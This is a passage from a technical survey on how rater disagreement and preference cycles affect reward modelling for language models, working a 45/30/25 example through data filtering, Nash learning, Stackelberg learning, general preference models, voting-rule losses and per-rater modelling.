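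Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered 40 million public comparisons using a "gold" reward model trained on labels that people had verified. For much of the data, they kept a comparison only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a group of language models. They present this partly as a way to deal with cycles, because it corrects or gives less weight to labels that contradict the gold model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the remaining 26 million comparisons beat every earlier open model on seven benchmarks, averaging 85.8. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6.

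The gold model is a Bradley-Terry model, so it contradicts at least one majority in every cycle. Suppose it has learned the ranking A, B, C from the 45/30/25 population. It then rejects the 30% of labels that favour B over A, the 25% that favour C over B and the 55% that favour C over A. That is 37% of all labels if the pairs are equally common. Whether the developer drops or flips these labels, every label in the resulting dataset supports the ranking A, B, C, which only 45% of raters hold. The filter removes both the cycle and the evidence of disagreement. A reward model trained on this dataset would put large gaps between the scores, so even weak optimisation would produce mostly A.

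In defence of the filter, most of the Skywork data are probably not like this. Language models tagged about three quarters of a large sample as objective and a similar share as low in controversy. When people checked some of the filter's decisions, they agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to flip one. In early experiments, mixing comparisons with opposite preferences also tended to teach the reward model superficial cues, such as formatting.

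These checks are less informative about matters of taste. Fewer than 20 annotators took part, following written guidelines for each comparison and discarding any they could not decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may miss minority preferences. One compromise would be to use their tags to filter the objective comparisons and leave the most controversial ones (about 6%) unchanged.

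*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators (2024)* reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and infers that most of the cycles were noise. This is plausible, but the benchmark results cannot confirm it, because removing real disagreement about quality could also raise scores on a benchmark that rewards a single standard.

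### Nash learning and the maximal lottery

A developer who wants to keep the cycle can train a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. This model doesn't give each response a score to maximise, so Munos and colleagues define the goal as a game. Two players each choose a policy, which assigns a probability to every response, and each player's payoff is the probability that a random rater prefers their response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can raise their payoff by changing only their own policy. Because the game is symmetric, raters prefer an equilibrium policy's responses to those of any other policy at least half the time. Social choice theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

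For a cycle among the three types ABC, BCA and CAB, with shares a1, a2 and a3, Pásztor and colleagues give the solution as 1 − 2a3 for A, 1 − 2a1 for B and 1 − 2a2 for C. In the 45/30/25 population, this means giving A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. To check that no response beats this mixture, we can average each response's probability of winning against it:

- A wins 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.50.
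- B wins 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.50.
- C wins 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50.

No other mixture beats the lottery either, because a mixture's win rate against it is an average of these three. A policy that always gives A wins only 45% of the time against C, so the lottery's worst-case win rate is five percentage points higher. In the textbook cycle, the difference is about 17 points.

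#### When the solution is a mixture

Liu and colleagues proved that cycles become almost certain when a fixed panel ranks enough responses. They also proved that, if there are no ties, Nash learning gives more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. It can therefore settle on a single response even when others form a cycle. In their example, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51%, so the solution always gives the fourth.

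Under the Luce model, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, so they expect mixtures to be common and to preserve minority preferences. The Condorcet result, like their result on cycles, holds for panels of fixed size. If Nash learning used the true pooled probabilities of a Luce population, it would always give the response with the highest weight.

Even when the solution is a mixture, it does not represent groups in proportion to their size. In the 45/30/25 population, B is the favourite of 30% of raters but appears 10% of the time, while C is the favourite of 25% and appears 40% of the time. B appears rarely because each response's probability equals the margin of victory between the other two, and C beats A by only ten points.

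A small change in the groups' shares can also change the mixture abruptly, although Munos and colleagues find gradual change, which they value, when the groups are nearly equal. With shares of 49%, 27% and 24%, the lottery selects A 52% of the time, B 2% and C 46%. With shares of 51%, 26% and 23%, A is a Condorcet winner and the lottery always selects it.

#### Is random output acceptable?

The main practical objection is that the same question can get different answers. Pásztor and colleagues note that this may be undesirable where users need consistent or decisive output. Two customers who ask about the same kind of refund should not get different decisions by chance.

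However, language models already choose their words partly at random, and the lottery adds variety only when no response wins a majority against each of the others. This should be rare for factual questions with a clear best answer. For a request for a poem or a holiday idea, variety seems harmless and may be welcome.

The amount of variety also depends on the penalty for moving away from the original language model. With penalty strength τ, the equilibrium gives each response y with probability proportional to

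(original probability of y) × exp(P(y over the policy) / τ)

where P(y over the policy) is y's probability of beating a response drawn from the equilibrium policy itself. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often, the results for the 45/30/25 population are:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| None | 50% | 10% | 40% |

With a strong penalty, the order is A, B, C, as with a scalar reward model. C becomes much more common than B only when the penalty is weak.

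Munos and colleagues train the language model against a blend of its current and original versions to keep it from cycling. They prove that an idealised form of this procedure converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty.

### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomness by having the players move in turn. A leader generates a response, and a follower takes that response as input and is trained to generate a better one. The leader's training accounts for the follower's reply, so its best choice is the response that loses to that reply by the smallest margin.

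In the 45/30/25 population, the leader's worst result is 45% with A, 30% with B and 25% with C, so it gives A and the follower replies with C. If the follower keeps responding to its own answers, it gives B and then A again. The leader's choice can differ from a scalar reward model's. In the earlier population with shares of 40%, 38% and 22%, the scalar model ranks B first, but the leader gives A.

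The follower is useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. In the textbook cycle, the user is certain to see their favourite within three answers, compared with a 70% chance in three independent draws from the Nash mixture. The table also includes a simpler option for the 45/30/25 population, which is to show the responses in the scalar model's order without repeats.

| Answers seen | Leader, then follower (A, C, B) | Independent draws from the lottery | Scalar order (A, B, C) |
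|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 36% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The scalar order does at least as well as following the cycle at every step, so the advantage over the lottery here comes from not repeating answers rather than from the cycle's order. However, real language models have no short list of responses to work through, and training a model to improve on its previous answer is one way to get a different one.

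#### Experimental results

In the first experiment, Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using a preference model trained on HelpSteer2. The leader did about as well as Nash learning, winning 50.3% of comparisons against it. The follower's responses beat the leader's 60.5% of the time and Nash learning's 59.4% of the time.

The follower had the benefit of a first draft, but a control suggests that not every model improves with a second attempt. When the model trained with Nash learning tried to improve its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time, and a model trained with a scalar reward won 40.3%. The scoring is a weaker point because the systems were trained and judged with the same preference model.

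The second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and outside benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare answers, here with a correction for length. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 33.4% | 75.2% |
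| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The judge preferred the follower's answers, but they followed instructions less reliably than the model's answers did before preference training. The gains also don't show that the method handled disagreement between raters, because a single language model, rather than a group of human raters, supplied the preferences in this experiment.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

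Preference models that take both responses as input must run once for every pair, which is slow when there are many responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models (2024)* introduced a faster alternative, the general preference model. It runs once per response to produce a vector, then computes the log-odds for any pair from the two vectors.

In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle and beats every response less than half a turn behind it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle. But a single circle cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three, because the three would have to lie in the half-circle behind it, and three points in a half-circle cannot form a cycle.

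Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this by adding an ordinary score. The log-odds for a pair are the difference between the two scores plus a cyclic term from the vectors. A response with a high enough score can beat everything else, whatever cycles exist below it. For the 45/30/25 population, the split looks like this, apart from rounding:

| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
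|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.51 | 0.72 |

The cyclic part is a third of the cycle sum from the previous section. Each score is the response's average log-odds against all the responses, so the split between the scores and the cyclic part depends on which responses are included. Adding a paraphrase of C would put B's score above A's, as it did for the scalar reward model, but the two parts would still add up to the same total for each pair.

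#### Measured gains

Huang and colleagues first tested the models on artificial data in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. The models first learned which response was best, which brought accuracy to about 75%. All but the model with one circle then learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster and ended up more accurate than the vector model with two circles.

Some tests of these methods use cycles built from ratings on several criteria, following the approach in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. For example, one response might beat a second on honesty, the second might beat a third on helpfulness, and the third might beat the first on another criterion. Such tests show that a model can learn a cycle, but not that disagreement between raters produces cycles in real data.

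They then trained the models on real preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where most tasks require a reward model to pick the best of four answers. The table gives the best result for each type of model.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Vectors only | Scores and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

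The combined model gains 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points over the better of the two alternatives. Huang and colleagues highlight the "Ties" questions, which have several equally good answers. But the Llama model's gain there, from 73.53% to 74.51%, appears to come from a single question, since the scores move in steps of about 0.98 points. Small design choices changed the overall results by similar amounts. For example, removing a restriction on vector length raised one Llama score from 70.67% to 71.25%.

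A benchmark gain does not show that representing cycles caused the improvement. When a question has one best answer, a scalar model can get it right by giving that answer the highest score, so no cyclic model is needed. Huang and colleagues also found that the vectors may carry some of the ordinary ranking. The extra parameters may simply make the reward model more flexible, which would still be a good reason to use it, but not the reason given for designing it.

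A more direct test would check, on prompts with many raters per pair, whether the gain is concentrated where the majorities form cycles. It would also need a baseline for cycles that arise by chance. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning (2026)* provides one for 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model and simulating the same number of votes from it 2,000 times.

#### Training language models with the split

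Huang and colleagues also used their model to train language models over three rounds. In round t, they multiplied the scores by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The weight of the cyclic part therefore rises from 0 in the first round to 0.42 in the third, while the weight of the scores falls from 2 to 1.58.

With preferences from the Gemma model, this reached a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which a language model judges the responses. A Bradley-Terry model with a standard training method reached 40.9%, and the vector model reached 42.1%. The improvement is large, but the schedule always gave the cyclic part less than half its full weight, so the result is weak evidence that representing cycles caused the improvement.

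*General Preference Reinforcement Learning (2026)* keeps the dimensions of the vector model separate during training. It compares several responses to the same prompt and scores each one on each dimension.

#### How much the cyclic part changes

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study how far such methods depart from a scalar reward. In their method, the language model repeatedly replaces its current response, favouring new responses that people prefer to it. They argue that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it optimises against the worst possible opponent, and that improving a response step by step is closer to how people refine an answer. In defence of Nash learning, its worst-case guarantee holds whatever alternatives a user has in mind.

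If the cyclic part is small, both methods provably stay close to the scalar solution and, to a first approximation, depart from it in the same way. The first training step gives roughly the scalar solution, and the second adds most of the correction for cycles. Developers may therefore need only two steps, which matters because each step takes a lot of computation for a large model.

A similar pattern appears in the 45/30/25 population, even though its cyclic part is not small. If the original model gives the three responses equally often and the method uses log-odds, repeated replacement settles at about 40% A, 32% B and 27% C. With a penalty of the same strength, the scalar reward model gives 40% A, 35% B and 25% C.

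### Changing the voting rule in the loss

A developer can also keep the scalar reward model and change how it resolves disagreement. The standard loss orders responses by their average win rates, as the previous section showed. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses based on two other voting rules: the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons.

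The Kemeny loss for a single label is

σ(−(score of preferred response − score of rejected response) / τ)

where τ now controls how smooth the loss is. When τ is close to zero, the loss is about 1 if the scores contradict the label and about 0 if they agree, so adding it up counts disagreements.

In the 45/30/25 population, the Kemeny rule chooses A > B > C, which contradicts 37% of the labels. The next best ranking, B > C > A, contradicts 47%. With shares of 40%, 38% and 22%, the Kemeny rule again gives A > B > C, while the standard loss gives B > A > C. The new loss therefore reverses one majority instead of two.

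#### What the new losses change

An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences among five to nine options, with one adjustable score per option. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the best Kemeny ranking than the standard loss did. In the tests with several groups of raters, it always ranked a Condorcet winner first. The tests did not involve language models, so they don't show how well the losses work when a network must generalise across prompts.

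The case for the Copeland loss is weaker. An and colleagues prove that it gets the direction of a single majority right, but the fitted scores may not follow the Copeland rule when several majorities conflict, because the expected loss weights each pair by its margin of victory and the Copeland rule ignores margins. In the 45/30/25 population, minimizing the loss ranks A first, B second and C third, whether its penalty on large score gaps is weak or strong. The Copeland rule gives a three-way tie, as does training on majority votes, which Xiao and colleagues recommend.

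Another problem is the size of the gaps between scores. For a single pair, the expected Kemeny loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the majority is only 51%. Without some other limit, the reward model can score two almost equally popular responses as far apart as a pair on which the raters were unanimous. The last training step responds to these gaps, so it could then favour one response far too strongly. A penalty on large gaps would help, but the developer would also have to choose its strength.

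An and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the underlying trade-offs, and a scalar model still cannot represent every majority preference in a cycle. But the method lets developers choose the voting rule deliberately instead of getting one as a side effect of the standard loss.

### Modelling raters separately

The cycle in the 45/30/25 population disappears if a developer treats the three types separately, because each type has an ordinary ranking that a scalar reward model can represent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, points to expectation-maximization as a way to do this. The method starts with a guess about the types, estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, refits the types using those estimates, and repeats the last two steps.

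Suppose the three rankings are known and a rater prefers C to A. The rater's ranking can't be ABC, so there is a 55% chance that it is BCA and a 45% chance that it is CAB. If the same rater also prefers A to B, the ranking must be CAB. If raters make no errors, answers on any two of the three pairs are enough to identify a rater's ranking. The method depends on linking each rater's answers, because pooled pairwise comparisons generally cannot identify the types.

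#### Personal rewards

If the developer knows each user's type, the language model can give everyone in the 45/30/25 population their first choice. Only 45% of people get their first choice if the model always gives A, and 36% do under the maximal lottery.

This approach requires the developer to learn something about every user. A new user has no record of past choices, and a rare type of user may provide too few labels to train a good model. Sharing one model across types and adjusting it for each user would reduce the data needed, and asking a new user a few questions could be enough to start with.

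Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A company may need one policy on medical advice, and a group may need one summary of its meeting. Personal rewards do not help in these cases, because someone still has to combine the preferences.

#### Averaging utilities

One way to combine the rater types is to give each type a utility for every response and average these utilities, weighting each type by its share of the raters. The resulting ranking is always transitive, as with the three people's average scores earlier. But if raters make no errors, their comparisons don't reveal how strongly each rater prefers one response to another, or whether one rater's preference is stronger than another's.

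Suppose every rater gives their favourite a utility of 1 and their last choice 0. This puts raters on a common scale by assumption, but still leaves the value of the middle choice unknown. If that value is m for everyone, the averages in the 45/30/25 population are

- 0.45 + 0.25m for A,
- 0.30 + 0.45m for B,
- 0.25 + 0.30m for C.

A has the highest average if m is below 0.75, and B does if m is above 0.75. The comparisons would be the same in either case.

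Errors provide some information about the strength of a rater's preference, because people make more errors when they are close to indifferent. But a rater may also make errors through carelessness. A rater's choices can be used to measure a utility gap only relative to that rater's noise, so comparing preference strength across raters this way requires assuming that they are all equally noisy.

The earlier population, with a hesitant 64% and a decisive 36%, shows how much this assumption matters. The larger group has utilities of 1.76 for A, 0.88 for C and 0 for B, and the smaller group has 10 for B, 5 for C and 0 for A. The weighted averages are 3.60 for B, 2.36 for C and 1.13 for A, so the overall ranking matches the smaller group's. This may be fair if the smaller group cares much more. If its members are only more careful, averaging lets them determine the whole ranking just because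 they answer more consistently.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response would help estimate the middle values, though people may use the same rating scale differently. A developer can also test how much the assumptions affect the ranking. In the 45/30/25 population, if every rater's values run from 0 to 1, A stays first for any shared middle value below 0.75, so a rough estimate of that value may be enough.
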